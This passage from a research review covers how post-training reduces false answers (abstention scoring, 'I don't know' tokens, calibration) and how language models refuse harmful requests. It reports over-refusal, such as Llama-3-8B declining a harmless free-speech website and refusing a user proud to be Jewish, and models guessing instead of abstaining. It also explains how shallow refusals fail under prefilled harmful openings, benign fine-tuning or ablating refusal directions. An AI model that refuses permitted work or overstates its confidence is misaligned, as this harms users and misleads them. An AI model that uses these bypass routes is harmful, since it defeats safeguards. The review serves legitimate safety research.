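The models are also small, and the results come from one configuration of data, architecture and random seed. Minder and colleagues measured values by comparing the probabilities of fixed answers, because models this small often hedge or refuse when they write freely. They used only instruction tuning after pretraining, so they don't know whether the persona would persist after reinforcement learning.

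They conclude that post-training "cannot install values that were not learned in pretraining", which seems too strong. In *Story Imprinting*, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories in which characters from elite universities argued for putting future generations first and other characters argued for helping people alive today. The model then favored future generations in 54.8% of its free-form answers, compared with 27.5% when the researchers assigned the universities at random. Both positions were surely in GPT-4.1's pretraining data, so the fine-tuning didn't introduce a new value, but a small amount of it was enough to change which position the assistant took.

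## What reduces false answers?

Post-training can change which position an assistant takes, but a model with a settled character can still say false things for at least three reasons. It may repeat an error that is common in its training text, such as the claim that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. It may lack a fact, such as someone's birthday, and give a plausible guess instead. Or it may have the information and still answer wrongly, as OLMo 2 and Apertus did with negated statements, even though their activations clearly separated the true statements from the false ones.

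A stop token fixes none of these false answers, because the answer is already wrong by the time the token appears. It helps only when invented text follows a correct answer, as when Baidu's model answered "Yes" and then wrote a web page.

### Errors learned from people

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) was the first to clearly measure how often models repeat human errors, using 817 questions about misconceptions in areas such as health, law and finance. People answered 94% of the questions truthfully, compared with 58% for the best model. The largest models were generally the least truthful, which makes sense if the errors come from the training text, because a larger model predicts that text better, including its errors.

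Post-training greatly reduces this problem, as InstructGPT and the Llama 2 assistants showed. The larger Llama 2 base model did worse than the smaller one, but after post-training the larger model did slightly better. Researchers still use the multiple-choice version of the test, including in *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026), because a program can score it easily. But the questions have been public since 2021, so newer models may have been trained on them, which makes a high score weaker evidence than it was.

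### Why a good predictor guesses

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a base model will still produce hallucinations, which are plausible false statements, even if every error were removed from its training text.

They start by connecting writing to an easier task, telling valid statements from false ones. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training text and half are random plausible falsehoods. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as "valid" when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. Then

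model's error rate ≥ 2 × classification error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their total probability in the training text. Pretraining keeps δ small, because if δ were large, training could lower the loss just by rescaling these probabilities.

The factor of 2 appears in both kinds of classification error. If the model accepts a false statement, that statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, so at least twice as often. If the model rejects true statements that make up 10% of the training text, they make up 5% of the test. With a small δ, the model must give everything it rejects a total probability of about 10%. Each rejected true statement gets at most 1/|E|, so together they account for very little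 of that 10%, and the rest goes to false statements.

For example, no pattern connects people to their birthdays, so if the training text never mentions someone's birthday, a model can't distinguish the correct date from the 364 wrong ones. It therefore can't reliably write the correct date either. It rarely gets Einstein's birthday wrong, because that date appears many times in the training text.

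Kalai and colleagues then estimate how many facts are missing from the training text, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of items seen exactly once estimates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The facts seen once indicate how many others the model has never seen, and they aren't necessarily the ones it gets wrong.

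The exact theorem also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples, so the guarantee is strong only for very large datasets. This term takes about 12 percentage points off the 20% with a million examples, but only half a point with a billion.

The proof covers training text that contains "I don't know". Such text doesn't solve the problem, presumably because a base model learns from it when the writers lacked an answer, rather than when the model itself lacks one.

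### Scores that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score.

Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs L points, a right one earns one point, and abstaining earns zero. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of

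p − (1 − p)L

The expected score from answering is above zero only when p, the probability of being right, is greater than L/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 3, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

A model asked 100 questions might have a 95% chance of answering each of 60 correctly and a 20% chance on each of the other 40.

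| Strategy | Right | Wrong | Score without penalty | Score with penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 65 | 35 | 65 | −40 |
| Abstain on the 40 hard questions | 57 | 3 | 57 | 48 |

A developer who chooses models by accuracy would pick the first strategy, although it produces more than ten times as many false answers. Real models show a similar pattern. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The older o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but more than three quarters of its answers are wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors. On its release in April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 set an accuracy record of 57% on another knowledge test, AA-Omniscience. According to the blog Live in the Future,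 it also gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining on nearly nine in ten of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can adjust how readily it guesses. They also tested a way to reduce errors in four leading models from late 2025. Each model answered twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The table shows the results without a stated scoring rule. The error rates are calculated from the published scores.

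| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but it lowered accuracy in every model, so a ranking by accuracy would place each model lower with the check than without it. When the questions stated the rule, the check improved scores at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is less relevant to abstaining, because with no penalty the model used its two answers to choose the better one.

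The same experiment suggests that scoring is only part of the problem. When the questions came with stated penalties of 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. The models had been told the rule but badly overestimated their chances of being right.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that some hallucination is guaranteed whatever the incentives, while Kalai and colleagues say it is inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a system that answers a fixed list of questions, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". It never hallucinates but answers very little, so the dispute is over how many errors a useful model has to make.

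Another objection is to how the theory defines a fact. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the theory's 2024 version, a fact was any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it said something true that wasn't in Wikipedia. The 2025 version defines errors separately, but it still assumes error-free training text, so it doesn't explain why models repeat misconceptions. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely say how sure they want a model to be.

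### An "I don't know" token

The most direct special-token remedy is a token that means "I don't know". Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, added one to Mistral-7B, a base model, and continued its pretraining on a billion tokens of ordinary text. Nobody had to label which facts the model knew, because the training used its prediction errors. Whenever the model's most likely next token was wrong, part of the training target moved from the correct token to the new one. That part was

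λ = ½ × (1 − p(correct token) / p(most likely token))

Suppose the text says that Paris is the capital of France, but the model gives "Germany" a probability of 0.5 and "France" 0.1. Then λ is 0.4, and the target becomes 60% "France" and 40% "I don't know". If the model's most likely token is correct, λ is zero, and an extra loss lowers the probability of the "I don't know" token. Without this extra loss and the factor of ½, training collapsed and the model put most of its probability on "I don't know" everywhere.

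Cohen and colleagues measured precision, the share of the model's answers that were right, and recall, the share of all questions it answered correctly. The two are equal for the original model because it always answers. They also tried a method with no new token, in which they sampled several answers from the original model and counted it as abstaining unless more than half agreed in meaning.

| Test | Original model | Token: precision | Token: recall | Sampling: precision | Sampling: recall |
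|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx | 71.2% | 88.5% | 65.5% | 88.0% | 65.4% |
| TriviaQA | 52.0% | 72.5% | 52.0% | 68.5% | 52.5% |
| PopQA | 35.5% | 78.1% | 20.5% | 68.7% | 20.4% |

On TriviaQA, the token cut wrong answers from 48% of questions to about 20% without reducing the number of right ones. On PopQA, it cut them from 64.5% to about 6%, but the model also lost over 40% of its right answers. The sampling method did nearly as well on two of the three tests, so much of the information about which questions the model couldn't answer correctly must have been available before the token existed. The token's advantage is that the model needs to generate only one answer.

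In a sample of 200 wrong outputs from the trained Mistral model, 68.5% gave the same wrong answer as before training. When Cohen and colleagues tested summaries, they had the software ignore the token because it was so likely to appear somewhere in a longer text. Recall collapsed in the two smallest models they tried, which had 70 million and 160 million parameters.

The formula also implies that this training can't correct a misconception. If the training text says that a broken mirror brings bad luck and the model predicts those words, λ is zero, and the extra loss makes "I don't know" less likely.

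*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) tests the model on the training questions before training it. The researchers had Llama 3.2-3B answer each question five times. If all five answers were wrong, they put an "I don't know" token after the correct answer in the training example. They also gave more weight to examples the model already tended to get right. The trained model therefore answers every question and then flags some of its answers as doubtful.

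| Test | Wrong answers, all | Wrong answers, among those flagged | Share of right answers flagged | Share of wrong answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general knowledge) | 70.2% | 92.1% | 11.4% | about 56% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 81.5% | 91.2% | 21.6% | about 51% |
| SciQ (science) | 37.4% | 78.3% | 3.7% | about 22% |

The last column is derived from the paper's other figures. On MedQA, flags have a precision of 91.2%, compared with 81.5% if every answer were flagged. On SciQ, flags are a good sign of error, but nearly four in five wrong answers have no flag. Accuracy fell by at most two points compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

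The token worked better overall at the end of the response than at the start. At the end, the model could use the answer it had written to decide whether it knew the answer, rather than having to decide beforehand. SEAL, a 2025 method, instead lets the model put probability on a rejection token at every step. According to *PRISM* (2026), SEAL then uses this probability to steer generation away from risky continuations. In the comparison by *What Models Know*, SEAL was about as accurate on familiar kinds of question but about four points less accurate on each of two unfamiliar sets.

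All these methods rely on some internal difference between what a model knows and what it doesn't. But a difference that looks like self-knowledge can have a simpler explanation. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found a direction in the activations of Qwen3-1.7B that separated admissions of ignorance from wrong answers. The ten tokens this direction favored most were all versions of the word "as", because nearly all the admissions began with "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". The direction mainly showed that the model was about to write this phrase.

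### Calibration before and after post-training

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 80% of the time when it gives its answer a probability of 80%. Such a model could follow the 75% rule perfectly. Expected calibration error measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) compared base and instruction-tuned models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test.

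| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |

The tuned Gemma 3 27B was right less than half the time. If its calibration error was all overconfidence, its average confidence was about 96%. The base model was at least as accurate, and its confidence matched its accuracy much more closely.

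Role markers can affect how sure a model is, but the chat template makes calibration slightly worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that, on average over six pairs of models, instruction tuning increased calibration error by 13.1% and the template added another 2.74%, presumably in percentage points. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. This resembles the earlier finding that models notice a false step less often when it is in their own reasoning.

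*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that a Mistral base model and a version with only instruction tuning were fairly well calibrated, but a version that also had preference training was much worse. This is probably because instruction tuning keeps the pretraining loss, which rewards accurate probabilities, while preference training doesn't. The finding fits the other results, because the released Gemma and Qwen assistants had been through more than instruction tuning. However, base models were underconfident when they reasoned step by step through mathematics problems.

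Post-training doesn't necessarily destroy a model's internal information about whether its answers are correct. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) found that activations predicted correctness more accurately in instruction-tuned models than in base models. Training with an "I don't know" token also improved these predictions. So a tuned model may contain better evidence about its errors than a base model while being more overconfident in its answers.

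Kalai and colleagues say that a model that doesn't hallucinate must be poorly calibrated. This is compatible with the above because they use "calibrated" in a different sense, to mean that the model's probabilities for whole statements match the training text. An assistant that says "I don't know" whenever it is less than 75% sure no longer writes like its training text, but its confidence in its answers can still be accurate.

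### Abstaining, searching and penalising errors

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the main remedies on the same four sets of factual questions. The table gives averages for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with and without retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. The remaining responses were abstentions.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Right, with retrieval | Wrong, with retrieval |
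|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 37.7% | 54.1% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 41.1% | 58.9% |
| Fine-tuning to abstain | 19.9% | 33.5% | 40.1% | 48.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, right or not | 36.7% | 63.3% | 52.2% | 47.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, abstaining scores zero | 31.0% | 20.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% |

Fine-tuning on correct answers made the model less truthful when it had no documents to consult. It stopped abstaining, probably because every training example had an answer, even when the model didn't know the fact. To teach the model to abstain, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each training question and changed the target to "I don't know" if none was right. This reduced errors, but without retrieval the model also gave over a third fewer right answers.

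Retrieval fills gaps in a model's knowledge, but it doesn't always reduce wrong answers. Here it raised accuracy by 5.6 points with prompting alone, but the model also abstained less, and the share of wrong answers rose slightly. For Qwen2.5-7B, however, retrieval cut wrong answers from 61.4% to 46.5%. Retrieved documents can be irrelevant or wrong, and Kalai and colleagues point out that a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing. Search also doesn't help a model that miscounts the letters in a word.

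The last two rows of the table differ only in the reward. In the first, a right answer scores +1 and anything else scores −1. The second is the same except that abstaining scores 0. The training method samples a group of responses to each question and favors those that score above the group's average. When a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the first reward gives them all the same score, but the second scores abstentions higher and so makes abstaining more likely. Changing this one number cut wrong answers from 63.3% to 20.5%, which is good evidence that incentives matter, though it also lowered accuracy by 5.7 points.

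This kind of training can also get stuck if every response in a group is "I don't know", because all the responses then have the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) is about this risk. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

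A model also shouldn't be trained to abstain when it has the knowledge but makes a mistake in its reasoning. *REIN* (2026) therefore rewards "I don't know" only if none of the sampled responses is correct or nearly correct, and separately trains the model to reflect on its reasoning. Reasoning can correct mistakes that a model makes in a quick reply. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word and counted one D.

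A newer experiment was less favorable to penalties. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B with penalties that varied with a confidence threshold stated in the prompt. Four versions of this training produced no consistent gains, though the experiment used only 504 questions, far too few to rule out a benefit from longer training. The result still illustrates a limit of the incentive argument, which is that a penalty determines when a model should abstain but doesn't give it an estimate of how likely it is to be right.

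They instead left the answering model unchanged and trained a separate set of parameters to judge its answers. This selector learned from 8,000 answers marked right or wrong, and the software showed an answer only if the selector's estimate exceeded the threshold. On TriviaQA, the selector raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%, compared with using the original model's confidence. On NQ-Open, a second set of factual questions that the selector hadn't trained on, it still scored higher than the original model's confidence, but lower than a system that always abstains.

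## What makes a model decline harmful requests?

When a model lacks a fact, it has to detect that it can't answer, but it may be able to answer a request for help with fraud very well. To decline that request, it has to recognise the harm and then write something other than the answer, and it can recognise the harm but still answer.

### Refusals in base models

Base models sometimes refuse harmful requests even before post-training. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested three base models on 100 harmful requests: Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. On average the models refused 48% of them, compared with 90% for their assistant versions. Both kinds of model refused 3% of harmless requests. The scoring looked for openings such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", so it probably missed some refusals.

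Kissane and colleagues then computed a refusal direction, the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. Adding it to the base models' activations raised their refusal rate above 88%. In Qwen and Gemma, the assistant's direction also worked in the base version, and removing it made the base models almost stop refusing. Post-training therefore seems to have strengthened a mechanism these two models already had. In LLaMA 1, removing the direction had no such effect, and the base model's refusals were short and blunt, unlike the long moral explanations of its assistant version.

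The pretraining data may explain the difference. Meta collected LLaMA 1's web text before ChatGPT came out, but Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 are newer, so their data may contain refusals by assistants. Commenters on the post added that Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's data, and that Alibaba had included instruction data in the pretraining of Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5.

Contamination can't be the whole explanation. A follow-up test in the comments used Pythia 12B, an older base model whose training data is public. It refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant". When the prompt also described a helpful and polite AI assistant, it refused all of them, although many of these refusals were claims that it didn't understand or couldn't help. The description was ordinary text about a character, so the result fits the idea that refusal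 depends on the persona. One commenter said that a base model would probably predict fewer scruples from a "henchman" than from an "assistant". Nobody tested Pythia without the labels, so the effect of the word "Assistant" alone is unknown.

Newer base models also refuse harmful requests at very different rates. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang et al., 2026) measured 48% for Llama-3-8B, 35% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 16% for Mistral-7B. It also found a small group of neurons in each model, under 1% of the total, that controls refusal. Each model refused every harmful request when the other neurons of the same type were switched off, and none when the small group was switched off instead. The perfect score doesn't show that the group can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, because a model that refused everything would get the same score. Repeated searches of one model found groups that shared only about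 a quarter of their neurons, so the model has several overlapping ways to refuse.

None of this is a dependable policy. A model that refuses 48% of harmful requests would let 520 out of 1,000 through. Kissane and colleagues also warn that small edits to a prompt can greatly change what a base model writes. A policy has to hold however the user words a harmful request, without refusing harmless ones.

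### Safety in the first few tokens

Post-training moves a model much closer to such a policy by changing how its responses begin. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) tested base models on 330 harmful instructions, starting each response with the first words of a refusal. The table shows how often the completed response was harmful.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B, base | Gemma-7B, base |
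|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With the longest opening, the base models were about as safe as their assistants, which gave harmful responses 0% and 2.1% of the time without one. People who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to comply, and a base model learns this from ordinary text.

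Assistants seem to use the same shortcut. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to these instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues also compared the next-token probabilities of assistants and base models along the text of harmful answers. The two differed a lot over the first few tokens and much less afterward, as Lin and colleagues had found for ordinary replies. The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

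p(answer) = p(first token) × p(rest | first token)

Training can bring this close to zero by lowering only the first factor, leaving the second almost unchanged from pretraining. The model's safety is then fragile because it depends on so few tokens.

Standard training doesn't teach a model to refuse once it has started to help. Human writers don't produce examples that begin to help with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never starts a harmful answer, so it never gets the low score that could correct one.

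Qi and colleagues therefore wrote the missing examples, 256 in all, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. During training, the refusal came immediately half the time, and otherwise after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. The loss counted only the refusal. They also mixed in ordinary instructions with Llama-2-7B-Chat's own answers, to keep the rest of its behavior the same, and they added no new token. When a response started with 40 tokens of a harmful answer, it ended up harmful 57.0% of the time before this training and 4.5% afterward. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

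Preference training can also suppress unsafe text later in the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged version of this training suppressed unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as the standard version.

Assistants can also refuse less often after a developer fine-tunes them for a harmless purpose. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of 138 such cases. Simple classifiers could still read from the activations whether a request was harmful, but the link between recognising harm and refusing had weakened. Qi and colleagues had found that protecting the first five tokens of the response helps to preserve this link. After Llama-2-7B-Chat learned to summarise dialogues, its rate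 of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. When the loss discouraged large changes to those first five tokens, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries were nearly as good.

An opening doesn't need to sound like a refusal to make a base model decline harmful requests. Wang, Dravid and colleagues tested several openings on the base model Olmo-3-7B in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026). When its response began with "I'm sorry", the model refused both harmful and harmless requests, including a harmless one about stopping a Python process. With one opening that contained "Okay", the model considered the request before responding, and 0.2% of its responses to unsafe requests were harmful, compared with 42.4% for a nearly identical opening.

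"Okay" contains no safety advice, so its effect must come from the training data, where it opens 83% of the synthetic examples of step-by-step reasoning. Wang and colleagues confirmed this for mathematics by replacing "okay" with "chicken" in the data and repeating the last part of pretraining. Starting a solution with "Chicken" then gave 37.2% accuracy, compared with 2.4% without the edit. They didn't repeat the edit for refusals, but if "chicken" can become a signal to reason, a reserved token can presumably become a signal to refuse.

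### A refusal token with an adjustable threshold

Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, put one of two new tokens at the start of every training response, "refuse" before refusals and "respond" before everything else. The model then predicts one of them before it writes a word to the user. The software can leave this choice to the model, or it can insert the refusal token whenever

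p(refuse | request) > T

where the operator chooses T. A lower threshold produces more refusals, without any retraining.

Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-3 8B base model on general conversations and about 10,000 refusals. The refusals covered unsafe requests and questions that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond what the model can do. They also trained some versions on about 1,000 contrast examples, which are harmless requests that resemble ones the model should refuse. They trained each version with and without the tokens, so we can separate the tokens' effect from that of the examples.

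| Examples added to general conversations | Tokens | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless lookalikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 55.2% | 1.3% |
| Refusals | No | 99.2% | 31.8% |
| Refusals | Yes | 99.5% | 32.9% |
| Refusals and contrast examples | No | 99.2% | 18.2% |
| Refusals and contrast examples | Yes | 99.5% | 13.3% |

The model learned to refuse from the examples, and the tokens added 0.3 points. Contrast examples did the most to reduce wrongful refusals. The tokens reduced them slightly further, but only alongside contrast examples, and the difference was about 19 of 379 test requests.

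The token's main contribution is an adjustable threshold, T. Setting T to 0.1 raised refusals of unsafe requests from 99.5% to 100%, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones from 13.3% to 22.8%. Separate tokens for five kinds of refusal gave finer control. Setting a low threshold for only two of them raised refusals of unanswerable questions from 85.6% to 93.6% and barely changed the rate of wrongful refusals.

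The model's response also doesn't always match the token. The model refused in about 97% of cases after "refuse", but it still refused in 14% of cases after "respond".

A developer could try to get the same signal from ordinary words by checking how likely the model is to begin its reply with "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) reports that this check flagged 93.2% of harmful requests and 7.0% of harmless ones in Qwen3-8B. It worked poorly in the older Qwen2-7B-Instruct because that model's refusals followed a less consistent pattern, even though both models use the same 22 tokens for these phrases. A reserved token should be more reliable because the developer decides how it appears in training.

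### A reset token

A refusal token comes before the response, so the model produces it based on the request alone. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that lets a model produce a reset token if its response starts badly, and then begin again. The software deletes everything up to that token, so the user sees only the new response.

In the first stage of training, instruction tuning, the model was given a request and an unsafe beginning of a response, and learned to continue with the reset token and a safe response. The loss excluded the unsafe beginning. In the second stage, preference training, one kind of pair ranked an unsafe beginning followed by a reset and a safe response above the complete unsafe response. Both start with the same unsafe text, so its probability cancels out of the comparison and the model gets no reward for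 starting badly. Another kind of pair discouraged resets after a safe beginning.

Two base models were trained with resets on 12,260 pairs of ordinary responses and 1,367 pairs about safety, then compared with models trained on the same data without resets. The test had 1,033 harmful requests.

| Model and training | Unsafe, no resets | Unsafe, with resets | How often the model reset |
|---|---|---|---|
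| Gemma-2-2B, instruction tuning | 10.6% | 9.0% | 2.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, preference training added | 10.8% | 6.1% | 60.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction tuning | 5.3% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, preference training added | 5.2% | 1.5% | 49.9% |

After instruction tuning alone, the models hardly ever produced the reset token, even though they had seen it used correctly. Preference training got them to produce it, which resembles the Baidu result with stop tokens, but it also made them reset too readily. Llama reset on half the requests, although the model without resets gave unsafe responses to only 5.2%.

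False resets delay answers but don't prevent them. On these harmful requests, users waited about a second longer for the first word, and useful output per second fell by 12%. Making the reset token slightly less likely removed most of this slowdown and kept a similar level of safety. In ordinary use, the models almost never reset.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the token from that of the new kind of example, because no version of the model was trained to recover without a reset. Qi and colleagues used examples to teach recovery without a token, so the token probably isn't necessary for changing course. It does mark which text the software should discard.

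Deleting a whole response makes less sense when only one sentence is unsafe. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) proposes going back to any point and replacing only the unsafe part, with separate settings for each safety policy. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) shortens this to two tokens, one for the kind of violation and one for the number of tokens to go back.

### A warning token

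The warning token in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens* (Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues, 2025) signals that the text is harmful or about to become so. It doesn't change the response, and the service provider decides what to do.

They trained three small assistants on harmful answers with the warning token inserted at a random place, usually near the beginning, and on 5,000 harmless requests. The loss had three parts:

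loss = a × W + b × D_after + c × D_harmless

W is the sum of −log p(warning token) over positions in the harmful answer up to the chosen place. The D terms are KL divergences from the original model, one for the text after the warning and one for harmless conversations, and they penalise the model for changing anything except the warning. In principle, this avoids the conflict in ordinary safety training, which has to replace a whole answer with a refusal.

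The software reads the token's probability at every step, rather than waiting for the model to write the token, and flags the response if this probability exceeds 0.1% in two of the models or 1% in the third. In tests where a user could influence the conversation but not the model's internals, refusals and flags together caught nearly all harmful responses. Scores on general knowledge tests hardly changed. Training used only single exchanges, but the warning still worked when a harmful request came after several harmless turns.

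Xhonneux and colleagues also trained a version with the warning token only at the start of the response. In most tests, it did about as well as the version whose token could appear anywhere. But after further fine-tuning had damaged the model's safety, the token that could appear anywhere separated harmful from harmless responses much better.

The examples alone determine what counts as harmful, as the researchers acknowledge. The token lets the model flag harmful content without changing its answer. This protects users only when the provider runs the software, since someone who runs the model privately can ignore the warning.

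### Reusing the assistant's role marker

The remaining remedy uses tokens that every assistant already has. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell et al., 2025) takes the role marker that opens an assistant message and inserts it again in the middle of a response. Safety training teaches the model to decide just after this marker whether to refuse, so repeating the marker prompts a new decision, now with part of the answer in context.

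In one version, the software makes a temporary copy of the response every 100 tokens, adds the marker and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software ends the response with that refusal. Otherwise it discards the copy. In the other version, a simple classifier reads the model's activations at the inserted marker, and the model writes nothing extra. Neither version changes the model's parameters, but the classifier needs training on 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful conversations.

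The table shows results for the assistant Gemma 2 9B. The first column of figures is the average over four sets of responses that already contained 500 tokens of harmful text.

| Method | Harmful responses stopped | Harmless requests refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant alone | 0.4% | 14.0% |
| Trained on recovery examples | 55.6% | 12.8% |
| Asked in words whether its response was harmful | 97.0% | 20.6% |
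| Role marker, model continues | 87.2% | 6.2% |
| Role marker, classifier reads activations | 99.9% | 0.4% |

The recovery examples use a method from Qi and colleagues. In its original form, the example responses went wrong for at most 100 tokens before recovering, which may be why the training stopped only about half of these much longer responses.

The harmless requests use alarming words on purpose. The last column counts warnings from the checks for the role marker and the question in words, but ordinary refusals for the assistant alone. The 0.4% figure therefore means that the classifier added few mistakes, not that it removed the assistant's own.

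When the model had to write the refusal itself, a plain-English question stopped more harmful responses than the marker did, so a special token isn't the only way to make a model recheck its response. The marker caused fewer false alarms, though. The classifier also worked much better on activations read at the marker than on those read at the last word of the response. Its accuracy at the marker was over 99.5% across several model families, which agrees with the earlier evidence that template positions collect information about refusals.

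The marker can only elicit behavior that the model learned in training. An assistant distilled from DeepSeek-R1 refused less reliably after the marker than models with stronger safety training, although a classifier could still detect the harm from its activations. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues didn't test pretrained base models. If the effect comes from safety training, the marker should do little in a base model without that training.

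### Wrongly refused requests

All these methods can make a model refuse too much. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 openly available assistants, mostly from 2023 to early 2025. The table gives results for five of them on a benchmark of harmful requests and harmless ones that look risky.

| Assistant | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
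|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Adjusting a single model's refusal threshold to reduce unsafe answers makes it refuse more harmless requests, and vice versa. Across the 21 models, however, the two error rates had almost no correlation (−0.03). Airavata did badly on both and Qwen did well on both, so a model can get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones instead of just becoming more or less cautious. The rates of unsafe answers are less certain because the two models used as judges often disagreed about which answers were unsafe.

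Many wrongful refusals followed from a single word or topic. Llama-3-8B declined to help with a website about free speech because it would contain "debatable content". It also refused to respond to a user who said they were proud to be Jewish, saying a response might seem discriminatory. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces such errors to harmless features of the harmful requests used in training. The closer a harmless request was to one of these triggers, the more likely the model was to refuse it. Training on harmless examples that contained the triggers reduced the errors and kept most of the protection, as the contrast examples did for Jain and colleagues.

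A chat template doesn't guarantee refusals. Like other assistants, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 has role markers and a stop token, but it complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026). Mistral hasn't published its safety data, so the reason is hard to establish.

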